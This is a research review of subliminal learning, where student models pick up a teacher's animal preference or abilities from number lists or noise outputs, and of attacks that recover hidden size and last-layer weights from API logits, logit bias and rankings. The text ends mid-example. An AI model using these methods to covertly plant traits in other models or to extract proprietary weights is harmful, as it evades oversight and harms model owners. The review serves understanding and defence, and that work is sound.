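Liminal training works better in language models. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that it suppressed much of the transfer of animal preferences between models while preserving most of what the student was supposed to learn. Penalties that were strongest late in training worked less well, and stopping training early did not prevent the transfer. Success on language models does not guarantee that the method removes the underlying cause, because in the one setting where researchers have measured that cause step by step, liminal training only postponed the effect.

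## What teacher and student must share for the transfer to work

In the MNIST experiments that succeeded, the student started as an exact copy of the untrained teacher. Li and colleagues call this shared initialisation a "strict prerequisite" for subliminal learning. Brockers and colleagues disagree. Their students learned to classify digits even when their hidden layers started from unrelated random weights, as long as the students had the teacher's two output heads. Most of the disagreement arises because the two groups replaced different parts of the student.

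### Which parts each experiment replaced

Li and colleagues base their claim on the student that started from different weights than its teacher and stayed at chance. They say only that the teacher began "from a different initial state" and don't mention keeping either head the same, so the two networks presumably differed everywhere. If so, the experiment shows that something in the starting weights has to match, but not what.

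Brockers and colleagues replaced one part at a time, with 20 runs per condition, in a network with two hidden layers of 256 units.

| Part of the student with new random weights | Student's accuracy on digits |
|---|---|
| None | Approaches the teacher's as auxiliary outputs are added |
| First hidden layer, second, or both | Lower, but recovers with enough auxiliary outputs |
| Auxiliary head | Severely reduced |
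| Class head | Chance, however many auxiliary outputs there are |

The student's training never changes its class head, so if the head starts out random, every ordering of its ten rows remains equally likely. Averaged over all the orderings, the student therefore labels one image in ten correctly, even if its hidden states match the teacher's perfectly. A single student can score higher by chance, and scores above 20% are not uncommon.

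This proof implies that Li and colleagues' student with different starting weights would score about 10% whether or not its hidden layers matter, so their result isn't evidence either way. Their derivation also leaves the question open. It uses identical starting weights to guarantee that the student's first step helps, or at least does no harm, but a student without that guarantee may still learn.

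The two positions differ little in practice. Two independently initialised networks have different heads and different hidden layers, so transfer between them should fail under either position.

### How a shared head can replace a shared backbone

The small network from the one-step derivation shows why the hidden layers don't have to match. Its two class logits are its two hidden numbers, and on the noise input the trained teacher's hidden state is (0.5, −0.5). Suppose the auxiliary outputs are the sum and the difference of the hidden numbers, so the teacher returns 0 and 1. A student with the same auxiliary head can return those values only if its hidden state is also (0.5, −0.5), whatever its backbone looks like.

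If the only auxiliary output is twice the first hidden number plus the second, the teacher returns 0.5. A student could match this with hidden numbers (0.5, −0.5), but also with (0, 0.5), which favours the wrong class. A student that starts with the teacher's backbone tends to move in a helpful direction anyway, but one with a random backbone needs more outputs to rule out the wrong solutions.

Brockers and colleagues estimate that a student with random hidden layers, $m$ auxiliary outputs and $d$ hidden numbers recovers the teacher's class signal at about $m/d$ of its strength. For 10 outputs and 256 hidden numbers, that is about 4%.

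They then tried 500 outputs and a million noise images in each of five passes. They also froze the teacher's class head and the student's auxiliary head during training. The students started with random hidden-layer weights and averaged 96.82% on digits, compared with 96.86% for their teachers.

This is close to ordinary distillation. Five hundred outputs of a known head determine all 256 hidden values, so the student was in effect copying the teacher's entire hidden state. Surprisingly, the student could classify digits even though it had copied the hidden state only on noise.

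The teacher and student backbones can have different designs. Students with one more or one fewer hidden layer than the teacher also learned, as did a convolutional student that shared only the heads with a fully connected teacher. The convolutional student had 337,620 weights and its teacher had 337,684.

A shared backbone can also partly make up for a mismatched auxiliary head. If the student's hidden states resemble the teacher's, fitting the student's auxiliary head to the teacher's outputs is a linear regression whose best solution lies near the teacher's head. The student can therefore correct its head during training, but until it does, it trains its backbone through the wrong head, which explains the severe loss of accuracy. If the backbone and the auxiliary head are both new, the theory predicts that the student will learn a randomly rotated version of the teacher's hidden states.

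A student needs either the teacher's starting backbone or its auxiliary head to learn useful hidden states, and does best with both. To turn those hidden states into the right digits, it also needs a class head close to the teacher's.

### When matching weights are not enough

Brockers and colleagues measured how closely the heads have to match by adding random noise to the student's. Let $r$ be the typical size of the noise divided by the typical size of the auxiliary head's own weights. For small $r$, their theory says that the average cosine between the student's first weight changes and the teacher's shrinks by a factor of at least

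$$\sqrt{1+r^2}$$

When the noise is as large as the weights, at most 71% of the alignment remains. The first hidden layer followed this prediction well, but the second lost its alignment faster. Adding more auxiliary outputs doesn't prevent this loss when there are far fewer outputs than hidden units, because each new output is distorted too.

Small amounts of noise in the class head do less damage, because the loss of accuracy grows with the square of the noise. A small error in the logits rarely changes which one is highest. But the noise stays in the student's class head, because that head is not trained.

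Shared initialisation is not always sufficient for transfer, partly because heads that match at the start can drift apart during training. When Brockers and colleagues made the last hidden layer very wide, the students' accuracy collapsed even though they shared all of the teacher's starting weights. The useful training signal for each row of the auxiliary head lies along one direction, but the gradient also contains noise along all the others. When the layer has thousands of units, the combined noise can outweigh the signal and rotate the head. Freezing the student's auxiliary head slowed the collapse considerably, while freezing the class head did little. Some of the decline remained with both heads frozen.

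The width of the student's first hidden layer also matters. If it is too narrow, the student can't reproduce the teacher's outputs. If it is too wide, the student fits the noise images it trains on but does worse on new ones. On EMNIST, which includes handwritten letters, the students' accuracy fell faster than the teachers' as the number of classes grew.

Even a well-matched student needs enough auxiliary outputs and noise images. Accuracy stopped at about 83% with only one output and 29% with only 1,000 images per pass. With so few images, the gradient is too noisy for extra outputs to help.

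### What an observer without the heads could learn

An observer could record every auxiliary output for every noise image without having either of the teacher's heads. Would those records give the observer the teacher's ability to recognise digits?

For any invertible matrix $R$,

$$W_h\, g(u) = \left(W_h R^{-1}\right)\left(R\, g(u)\right)$$

The recorded outputs are therefore equally consistent with the teacher's hidden states $g(u)$ and with a transformed version $R\,g(u)$ read by a different head. With enough outputs, the observer can work out the hidden states, but only up to such a transformation. The class logits are $W_z\, g(x)$, and the observer knows neither $W_z$ nor $R$.

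The observer could still train a network to reproduce the outputs and then show it real digits. If the training worked, the network would probably put most of the 3s in one region of its hidden space and most of the 7s in another. The observer couldn't tell from the recordings which region to label "3", but could find out by fitting a new class head to a few labelled digits, as one fits a probe.

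The information in the outputs is what the best possible decoder could recover, but a given receiver may recover less, depending on what it already has. A student with the teacher's heads has a suitable decoder from the start. An observer with labelled digits can build one. An observer with neither can only sort the outputs into groups, without knowing which digit each group represents.

When people say the teacher's knowledge is "in" its auxiliary outputs, they can only mean the first of these. A student that learns nothing from the outputs doesn't prove that they are harmless. The student of Chauhan and Shah's teacher with the highest learning rate was guessing, for example, but a different student might do better with the same outputs.

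### One head for numbers and animals

A language model computes the scores for "cat" and "713" with the same vocabulary head, so researchers cannot replace the head for one and keep it for the other. In the usual experiment, they instruct a teacher model to love cats and have it continue lists of numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything other than numbers, train a fresh copy of the same model on the rest, and ask this student for its favourite animal.

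Li and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, training the student on up to 10,000 lists. The model answered "cat" in 3.1% of 2,000 replies before training and 91.1% afterward. A control student, trained on numbers from a teacher without the instruction, answered "cat" in 2.9%. With the same model and animal but two passes through the data instead of ten, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* reports an average of 67.7% over six runs, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 49.0% to 86.4%.

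The transfer also depended on the prompts. Li and colleagues found that 63.1% of the student's replies named cats when the teacher had answered prompts made of random words, compared with 34.3% when it had answered medical questions. They attribute the difference to random inputs activating more of the network, the same explanation they give for their MNIST results.

They also argue that a vocabulary head passes on everything in the hidden state, because it has far more outputs than the hidden state has dimensions. This is a good argument about students that copy the teacher's full list of scores, but the student in the number experiment received only the tokens the teacher chose, which contain much less information.

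Brockers and colleagues suggest treating the vocabulary head's weights for number tokens as the auxiliary head and its weights for animal tokens as the class head. If this is right, models with similar vocabulary heads might pass traits to each other even if their hidden layers differ. They leave this for others to test.

### Entangled tokens

Zur and colleagues proposed in 2025 that number tokens can pass on a preference for an animal because they are entangled with animal tokens. The vocabulary has many more tokens than the hidden state has dimensions, so the head's weights for different tokens have to share directions. In the three-token vocabulary from the start of the report, the logits are the first hidden number, the sum of the two hidden numbers, and the second hidden number. Raising the first hidden number to favour the first token therefore raises the second token's logit by the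 same amount. If the first token were "owl" and the second "087", a teacher that favoured owls would write "087" more often, and a student trained to write "087" would come to favour "owl".

The best evidence for this comes from *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026), which masked the token for the trait in experiments on Qwen3.5-0.8B and Pythia-410M and measured how the other tokens' logits changed. Logits rose more for tokens whose output weights resembled the trait token's, with a rank correlation of 0.44. Training on random tokens of similar frequency transferred nothing. Freezing the vocabulary head made no difference, so the student's changes must have been in its backbone. This looks much like the auxiliary head in the MNIST experiment.

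The number experiments fit the idea less well. In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues removed the entangled numbers from the training data and found that students still acquired the preference. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* also objects that entanglement doesn't explain why a student that names the cat as its favourite animal never names it as its least favourite. A student that had merely raised the score for "cat" should give that answer to both questions.

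The similarity of output weights may also matter less in large models. *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026) compares the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 on the same 18 concepts, without training either. The similarity between the output weights for an animal and those for a number was a worse predictor of behaviour in the larger model. Entanglement is probably one way a preference passes from teacher to student, but the evidence suggests it isn't the main one in the number experiments.

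### Divergence tokens and number frequencies

Schrodi and colleagues propose instead that the preference transfers mainly through a small share of the tokens. A teacher that loves cats and one that loves owls would write the same next token at most positions in a list of numbers, but they would write different ones at about 5% to 18% of positions, called divergence tokens. Students trained only on the divergence tokens still acquired the preference, while students trained on all the other tokens acquired little or none of it.

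This is good causal evidence about where the signal is, but it doesn't explain how a few numbers lead the student to the right animal. Schrodi and colleagues add two clues. Training a single early layer of the student is enough for the transfer, and paraphrasing the prompts mostly prevents it, even when the biased teacher writes the paraphrases.

To test whether particular numbers encode the animal, they also shuffled the numbers across the teacher's replies, which kept every number but destroyed its context. Shuffling sharply reduced the transfer in Qwen and Gemma models, as Cloud and colleagues had already found in GPT-4.1 nano.

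Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, got a different result with small models that had no instruction training. They counted how often each number came first in the biased teacher's replies, then built new lists by drawing every number independently with those frequencies. The new lists produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer in Pythia-160M models and 5% to 36% in OLMo-1B models. So number frequencies carry much of the preference in some models, while in others it depends mainly on context.

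### Log-linear structure and random numbers

Aden-Ali and colleagues (2026) attribute the effect to an approximately linear structure in models' log-probabilities. A system prompt such as "you love cats" slightly shifts the log-probabilities of many unrelated responses in a consistent pattern. Each response that fits the pattern is weak evidence of the prompt, and training on thousands of them adds up to a large change.

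If this is correct, the teacher doesn't have to write anything. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) summarizes Logit-Linear Selection, a method from Aden-Ali and colleagues that takes an existing dataset of preferred and rejected responses and keeps the examples that agree with a prompted teacher. Students trained on the selected examples acquire the bias, which can pass between model families. However, Tang and colleagues note that ordinary text can carry much more meaning than numbers. Some of that transfer may work through subtle hints that any reader could in principle pick up.

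Uniformly random numbers avoid this problem. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) used no teacher. They took 19,990 prompts to continue a list of numbers and filled in the replies with a random number generator. They then changed a model's favourite animal by choosing which of these numbers not to train it on.

1. Train Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on all the random numbers.
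2. Compute the gradient that would make this trained model name elephants as its favourite animal, minus the average gradient for 16 other animals.
3. Score each random number by how well its own training gradient lines up with the result.
4. Start again from the original model and train it on the same lists, but leave the most anti-elephant numbers out of the loss.

The original model named elephants 17% of the time. The rate rose to 80% after Long and Paulo masked the 27% of numbers with the most anti-elephant scores, and fell to about zero when they masked the most pro-elephant numbers. Masking random numbers had almost no effect. The method also raised the rate for cats from 2% to 54% and for wolves from 4% to 45%, but for snakes only to somewhere between 6% and 8%.

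The random numbers contained no information about elephants until Long and Paulo used the model's own gradients to choose which ones to mask. Kitkana and Arora's MNIST experiment removed a tiny helpful component from every training step. Long and Paulo instead removed harmful components, and the many small helpful ones that remained added up.

When Long and Paulo masked one tenth of the ranked numbers at a time, the elephant rate rose steadily from 1% when they masked the most pro-elephant tenth to 50% when they masked the most anti-elephant tenth. This supports the log-linear account's claim that many weak effects accumulate, and counts against the idea that a few special tokens are always responsible. The useful numbers varied between models, and even between versions of one model trained with different random seeds, so there is no universal code for elephants. Long and Paulo call their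 results preliminary and say they are unsure why the method works.

### Steering vectors

A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal state to change its behaviour. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* argues that the teacher's instruction works mostly like such a vector and that the student learns to apply a similar one to itself. The teacher's vector is the average difference that the instruction makes:

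$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\,h(\text{trait prompt}, x) - h(\text{neutral prompt}, x)\,\right]$$

Here $h$ is the model's internal state at a chosen layer and $x$ is a request for numbers. The student's vector is the average change that training makes to its internal state on the same requests.

The two vectors grew more alike during training, though this could be a side effect. The interventions are stronger evidence. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote numbers, but kept the instruction, the students acquired almost none of the preference. Adding the vector without the instruction was enough for the students to acquire it. Undoing the change along the student's vector after training removed more than half of the effect.

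The account also predicts which traits will transfer. Among 16 animals, the ones the vector could make Qwen name as a favourite tended to be the ones students picked up from numbers (correlation 0.75). Neither method worked for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) provide further support in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*. They trained vision-language models on number sequences and found that the preference also changed how the models represented images. A constant component of the student's change explained much of this shift.

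*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) directly contradicts part of the account. It analyzed activations and found that students of steered teachers imitate a steering vector, but students of prompted teachers, the kind used in the standard experiment, do not. The interventions are stronger evidence than a comparison of activations, at least for the models on which researchers have performed them. But they leave part of the effect unexplained, as *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* acknowledges.

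Its claims about training methods have held up less well. Most of these experiments use LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the model's weights, and Adam, an optimiser that scales the step for each weight separately. In three models, training all the weights did not transfer the preference, and in Qwen, plain gradient descent did not transfer it even with LoRA. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA in its title. But Tang and colleagues transferred a preference in Pythia-160M by training all the weights with plain gradient descent, so neither LoRA nor Adam is essential, although both may make the effect easier to produce.

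The steering-vector account doesn't cover the MNIST case, because students that could learn only constant offsets stayed near 10% accuracy. In the last hidden layer, for example, adding the same vector to every hidden state adds the same ten numbers to every image's class logits. This can make a network answer "3" more often, but it can't supply the features that distinguish a 3 from a 7. Giving a student a favourite animal takes only a constant push toward one answer, which may be why a single vector works so well there.

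Abilities that depend on the input are therefore a harder test. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), researchers trained a Qwen model to count letters with 97.6% accuracy, then had it answer unrelated instructions. They trained a copy of the original model on those answers. This student counted letters better than a control student, which scored 26.6%, but remained far less accurate than the teacher. A constant vector could hardly have taught the student to count, though it could have made the student more careful in general.

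Some of these explanations are compatible. Divergence tokens show where the signal is in the data, log-linearity describes how weak signals add up, and a steering vector describes what the student acquires when the trait is a simple preference. Of the four, only entanglement has failed a direct test as a general explanation of the number experiments.

### Whether language models need the same starting weights

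Most attempts to pass a preference between different language models through numbers have failed. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* reports no transfer between Qwen and OLMo in either direction, for cats, dogs or tigers. Numbers from Qwen2.5-7B also had no clear effect on Qwen2.5 models of four other sizes. The letter-counting ability did not transfer to Nemotron, a model from another family, which scored 9.5% after training on the teacher's answers, compared with 9.3% for its control.

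*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* concludes from such failures that the two models must share their starting weights. It argues that the signal depends on noise-like structure in the weights, which two models would not develop independently. In support, it reports that adding random noise to the weights of both teacher and student made the transfer 2.7 times stronger in Gemma and 1.8 times stronger in Llama.

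Tang and colleagues tested the requirement using small models whose developers had varied the starting weights, the order of the training data and the data itself. They trained thousands of students with many settings and counted how many developed a stronger preference than every control student.

| What differed between teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students (percentage points) |
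|---|---|---|
| Pythia: nothing | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia: data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia: starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia: starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo: nothing | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo: training data | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo: starting weights | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo: starting weights and training data | 37% | 2.5 |
| Model size (Pythia 160M and 410M) | 18% | 1.9 |
| Architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

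All of these results are well beyond chance. Among the pairs with different architectures, 774 students beat every control, whereas more than 229 would do so by chance only 5% of the time. Shared starting weights are therefore not strictly necessary for the transfer in language models.

But the gains between different models are small, and the last column leaves out the students that did not beat the controls. In Pythia, the strongest results between different models often came after long training that also made the students worse at ordinary text. An experiment with one standard recipe could easily miss an effect that appears in one run out of seven. This may explain the failures with larger models, although those models had also received instruction training.

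The OLMo rows suggest that similar training data can matter as much as similar starting weights. Students that shared only the training data with their teacher did slightly better than students that shared only the starting weights. Perhaps models trained on the same text arrange their tokens similarly, which would give them the partly compatible heads that Brockers and colleagues' suggestion requires. Tang and colleagues did not measure whether this happens.

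Pairing versions of a model saved at different points in its pretraining separated the teacher's part in the transfer from the student's. The strength of the transfer was roughly the product of two factors, one for the teacher's version and one for the student's, and these did not develop together. In experiments where students copied the teacher's next-token probabilities, a teacher from step 2,000 could pass its preference to students from much later versions, but later teachers passed almost nothing to a student from step 2,000. Later students did pick up the preference from the later teachers, so those teachers' outputs contained it, but the early student couldn't use it.

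With full next-token probabilities, transfer between different models was much more common, occurring in 26 of 30 pairs. Students that shared the teacher's base model had no consistent advantage. Transfer is less mysterious here because the student receives the teacher's scores for animal names even when the text has nothing to do with animals. The teachers ranked words related to their favourite animal among the ten most likely tokens more than a hundred times as often as the original model did. In a variant that used only the teacher's highest scores, Tang and colleagues removed the animal names from the training loss. A student with the same base model as its teacher still acquired some of the preference, but almost none of it passed from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M.

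## What logits reveal about a model's weights

A language model's vocabulary head computes every token's score from the same hidden state, a list of a few thousand numbers. This sharing may explain the link between "owl" and "087", and it also limits which combinations of scores the model can produce. Someone with enough complete lists of scores can use these limits to work out the size of the hidden state and much of what the last layer contains.

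### The output subspace

Suppose the final hidden state $h$ has $d$ numbers. The head's weights form a matrix $W$ with one row for each token and one column for each hidden number, and the logits are $z = Wh$. If $c_1, \dots, c_d$ are the columns of $W$, then

$$z = h_1 c_1 + h_2 c_2 + \dots + h_d c_d$$

The prompt changes only the hidden numbers $h_1, \dots, h_d$, not the columns. Every logit vector is therefore a weighted sum of the same $d$ columns, and the set of all such sums is a subspace with at most $d$ dimensions. This proof holds for any backbone. If the head also adds a fixed constant to each logit, the vectors span at most one more dimension.

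The simplest case has three tokens and one hidden number. Let $W$ be the column (1, 2, −1). A hidden number of 3 gives the logits (3, 6, −3), and a hidden number of −0.5 gives (−0.5, −1, 0.5). If the outputs are plotted with one axis per token, they all fall on one line through the origin. No prompt can make this model produce (3, 6, −2), because that point is not on the line. Anyone who knows the line can work out all three logits from any one of them.

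Interfaces usually return log-probabilities instead of logits, but the same restriction holds once the average is subtracted. Log-probabilities are logits with the same number added to each, so subtracting the average from either list gives the same result. The logits (3, 6, −3) have an average of 2, which leaves (1, 4, −5). The corresponding log-probabilities are about −3.05, −0.05 and −9.05, and subtracting their average of −4.05 also leaves (1, 4, −5). Because subtracting the average is a linear operation, the results still lie in a subspace with at most $d$ dimensions, which here is the line through the origin and (1, 4, −5). Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, prove the same for the probabilities themselves, using unusual definitions of addition and multiplication that make the set of probability distributions a vector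 space.

The softmax does hide one kind of change to the head, which is adding the same number to every entry of $W$. Adding 1, for example, gives (2, 3, 0), and a hidden number of 3 then produces the logits (6, 9, 0) instead of (3, 6, −3). Every logit has risen by 3, so the probabilities are the same, and an observer who sees only the probabilities can't tell the two heads apart.

### Counting the hidden numbers

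Suppose an observer collects logit vectors for many prompts and makes them the columns of a matrix $Q$. Then $Q = WH$, where $W$ is the output head's weight matrix and the columns of $H$ are the $d$-dimensional hidden states for those prompts. Each of the first $d$ logit vectors is usually linearly independent of the earlier ones, but every later vector is a weighted sum of those before it. The number of independent vectors therefore stops rising at $d$, provided that the head and the collected hidden states both use all $d$ dimensions.

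Rounding complicates the count, since it makes every vector slightly independent of the others. The singular value decomposition handles this by writing the table as $Q = U\Sigma V^\top$. The columns of $U$ are perpendicular directions, and the singular values in $\Sigma$ measure how much of the data lies along each, from most to least. In the three-token model, the outputs (3, 6, −3) and (1, 2, −1) have singular values of 7.75 and 0. If an error turns the last logit into −0.9, the values become 7.73 and 0.09. The second value is no longer zero, but it is clearly too small to indicate a real dimension. With real models, the observer looks for the largest ratio between neighbouring singular values.

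Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, tested this on six open models whose dimensions they could check.

| Model | Actual hidden dimension | Recovered dimension |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 8,192 |

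The figure for GPT-2 Small reflects more than measurement error. The researchers examined the model's hidden states for 10,000 prompts and found only 757 directions in use. At higher numerical precision all 768 appeared, but about a dozen were much weaker than the rest. The count therefore measures how many dimensions a model noticeably uses, which can be fewer than its design provides. The count can also be too high, as when Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small appear to have 1,024 hidden dimensions by adding extra directions to the head and feeding them faint random noise.

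Storing the weights less precisely did not hide the dimension. The count for LLaMA 7B was the same with 4-bit and 8-bit weights as with 16-bit ones.

The same analysis can show how the model normalises its hidden state before the head. LayerNorm, one common method, removes one dimension by subtracting the average of the hidden numbers, but it usually then adds a fixed offset that hides the loss. Subtracting the average output over all prompts cancels the offset, so the count of dimensions falls by one. With RMSNorm, the other common method, the count stays the same. Carlini and colleagues saw the drop in the outputs of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, which fits their understanding that these models inherited LayerNorm from GPT-2.

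### Recovering the last layer

The decomposition that gives the hidden dimension also gives the head's weights, up to an unknown transformation. Keep only the $d$ large singular values. Multiplying $Q = U\Sigma V^\top$ by $V$ gives $QV = U\Sigma$, and since $Q = WH$,

$$U\Sigma = W(HV) = WG$$

The observer can compute the left side from the outputs. The right side is the true head multiplied by $G$, a $d \times d$ matrix that the observer doesn't know.

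In the three-token model, $G$ is a single number. The output (3, 6, −3) could come from a head of (1, 2, −1) and a hidden number of 3, or from a head of (3, 6, −3) and a hidden number of 1, so the observer learns the direction of the head's weights but not their scale. In GPT-2 XL, the head has about 80 million weights and $G$ has 2.56 million, so the outputs determine nearly everything about the head except how its hidden dimensions are labeled and scaled.

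More queries can't remove this uncertainty completely. Replacing the hidden state $h$ with $Rh$ and the head $W$ with $WR^{-1}$ leaves the logits unchanged. The same was true for the observer who recorded an MNIST teacher's auxiliary outputs. Carlini and colleagues proved that the earlier layers of a standard transformer can always be changed to produce $Rh$ when $R$ is a suitable rotation. Two models can therefore have different last layers and give identical outputs to every prompt.

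An observer could in principle reduce $G$ to a rotation. Normalisation gives every hidden state nearly the same length before any final rescaling, so the states lie on a sphere in $d$ dimensions. The head stretches this sphere into an ellipsoid, the many-dimensional equivalent of an ellipse, and the observer can work out the stretching from its shape. Five points determine an ellipse in a plane, but the number needed grows with the square of the dimension.

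In *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) accurately fitted the ellipse for a model with one million weights and a hidden dimension of 64. They calculated that OpenAI's small babbage-002 model, with a hidden dimension of 1,536, would require about 1.18 million outputs, which would have cost about $1,000 at September 2025 prices. For gpt-3.5-turbo, the cost would exceed $150,000. Running time is a larger obstacle because it grows with the sixth power of the hidden dimension, so doubling the dimension makes the computation take 64 times as long. Extrapolating from small ellipses, they roughly estimated that the computation for a typical model with 70 billion weights would take thousands of years.

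The method recovers only the last layer, which in LLaMA 7B holds about 131 million weights, or 2% of the model. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend it to earlier layers, because those layers are not linear. They also saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer. Someone who has it still can't run the model without the hidden state for each new prompt.

### From a few visible scores to all of them

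Counting a model's hidden dimensions requires scores for the same tokens on every prompt, and there must be more of these tokens than hidden dimensions. Interfaces show far fewer scores. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) puts the usual maximum at 20 per request, and OpenAI's interface showed five when Carlini and colleagues studied it. The logit-bias setting made the missing scores available.

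Suppose the interface to the three-token model with logits (3, 6, −3) shows log-probabilities for only the top two tokens, so the third is not visible. If a customer adds 10 to the third token's logit, it rises to 7 and the token appears with the second, whose logit is still 6. The bias changes every token's probability, but the gap between the two visible log-probabilities still equals the gap between the biased logits, which is 1. Subtracting the bias of 10 shows that the third token's original logit is 9 below the second's. Repeating this for other tokens recovers the complete list of logits, apart from the common offset that the softmax hides.

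Once the observer knows the output subspace, recovering a complete output takes fewer requests. In the example, one logit determined the other two. In general, about $d$ scores determine the rest. For a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and an assumed hidden dimension of 4,096, Finlayson and colleagues estimated in 2024 that this would reduce the number of requests per complete output from 20,000 to 800. PILS uses the same fact to reconstruct prompts from only slightly more than $d$ scores per step.

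Hiding the scores doesn't fully prevent this if customers can still change which token the model chooses. Morris and colleagues used a binary search on the bias of one token at a time. Carlini and colleagues found it more efficient to adjust many tokens together. Each time the model chooses a token, the observer learns that its biased logit is at least as high as the others, and many such comparisons confine every logit to a narrow range. Their best version needed 3.7 requests per logit for 18 bits of precision, while their simple binary search needed 10 for about 7 bits. Since the interface accepted biases on at most 300 tokens, each reply could distinguish only about 300 outcomes, or roughly 8 bits of information. Carlini and colleagues calculated that their method was within a factor of two of this limit, under a simplified assumption about how the logits are distributed.

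### The disclosures of 2024

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tried their attack on five of its models that were available on 1 January 2024. They recovered the entire last layers of ada and babbage, up to the matrix $G$, for $4 and $12. The attack showed that the two models have hidden dimensions of 1,024 and 2,048. After the researchers aligned the recovered weights with the real ones, the typical error was below 0.0007. For comparison, randomly initialised weights differed from the real ones by about 0.02 in the open models they tested.

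For the other three models, they recovered only the hidden dimension. OpenAI confirmed that all five dimensions were correct. The researchers published the dimension of babbage-002, 1,536, but withheld those of two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo at OpenAI's request. They estimated that extracting the full last layer of the cheaper version would cost about $2,000. They deleted the data they had collected.

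Finlayson and colleagues discovered the same weakness independently and did publish an estimate for gpt-3.5-turbo. In February 2024, they collected nearly 6,000 complete outputs and found that the singular values dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650. They still estimated the hidden dimension at about 4,096, arguing that developers traditionally choose powers of two and that faulty outputs make the count too high. For example, if 504 of the outputs had been corrupted, a model with a hidden dimension of 4,096 would seem to have one of 4,600.

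Some corruption is plausible, since OpenAI's interface randomly returned one of several slightly different sets of scores for the same request, and the researchers had to assemble each complete output from many requests. But they didn't identify the faulty outputs, and 504 faulty outputs would be about one in twelve. The argument from powers of two is also weak, because OpenAI's babbage-002 has 1,536 hidden numbers, GPT-2 XL has 1,600, and two of the LLaMA models have 5,120 and 6,656.

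The measurement alone supports only an upper limit of about 4,650, the figure Finlayson and colleagues used in 2025 to estimate the cost of fitting the ellipse. Even this limit applies only to the dimensions the model noticeably uses, as GPT-2 Small shows. The 2024 paper also includes a guess that gpt-3.5-turbo had around 7 billion active weights, because most known models with 4,096 hidden numbers do. That guess depends on the uncertain correction, and the total could be much higher if the model activates only some of its weights for each token.

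Carlini and colleagues told the affected companies about the attack before publishing it. OpenAI then stopped logit bias from influencing the log-probabilities it returned, so customers could no longer use a bias to reveal a hidden token's score. Google also changed its interface to prevent the attack or make it more expensive. *From Models to Services* (2026), a review of attacks on hosted models, cites these changes as evidence that an interface's design directly affects how well it protects a model.

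OpenAI's change made extraction more expensive. Carlini and colleagues estimated that their attack was ten times cheaper with both biases and log-probabilities. Methods that use only the model's choice of token remained possible, because a bias could still alter that choice.

### Rankings without scores

An interface that hides the scores but lists the tokens in order of probability also reveals something about the last layer. In the three-token model, the first and third logits always move in opposite directions, so a prompt that moves one of those tokens up the ranking tends to move the other down. Across many prompts, the correlations between tokens' ranks approximate the correlations between their logits, which the output head largely determines.

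*Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues, 2026) turned this into an extraction method by replacing each logit with the token's position in the ranking and then applying the same singular value decomposition. The paper proves that unlimited rankings determine the output subspace if the hidden states follow a Gaussian distribution and every token's logit varies by the same amount from prompt to prompt. That proof uses a slower procedure, and the paper shows only that the singular value decomposition finds the subspace approximately, provided that the logits of different tokens are also weakly correlated. In tests on real hidden states, equal variation held for most tokens, but the Gaussian distribution was only a rough approximation.

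The method still worked fairly well on Pythia 70M, a small open model with a hidden dimension of 512. The singular values dropped sharply after position 512, which revealed that dimension. The estimate of the last layer improved with more rankings but remained much less exact than an estimate from logits. The estimated layer and the real one could produce almost none of the same rankings.

The method also needs rankings much longer than a top-20 list. For Pythia 70M, they had to include more than about 16,000 of the 50,304 tokens before the estimate matched the real last layer more closely than did the last layer of a sister model trained on slightly different data.

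This result weakens one of the defences Carlini and colleagues proposed, which was to replace logit bias with a list of banned tokens. A customer could ask for the most likely token, ban it, and repeat until they had the complete ranking. With Pythia 70M's vocabulary, however, this would take about 50,000 requests for each prompt, and the method needs well over 512 prompts.

### What rounding adds

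All of these methods recover differences between logits but not their absolute level. In exact arithmetic, no method could recover that level, because adding the same number to every logit changes neither the probabilities nor the effect of any bias. In *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (October 2026), Chen and Gong showed that rounding can reveal the absolute level even when the interface returns only the chosen token.

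Computers store floating-point numbers with a fixed number of significant digits, so they round larger numbers more coarsely. A computer that keeps three digits stores numbers just below 100 to the nearest 0.1 and numbers just above 100 to the nearest 1. Suppose one model gives two tokens the logits 99 and 97, and another gives them 95 and 93. The gap is 2 in both cases, so the probabilities are identical.

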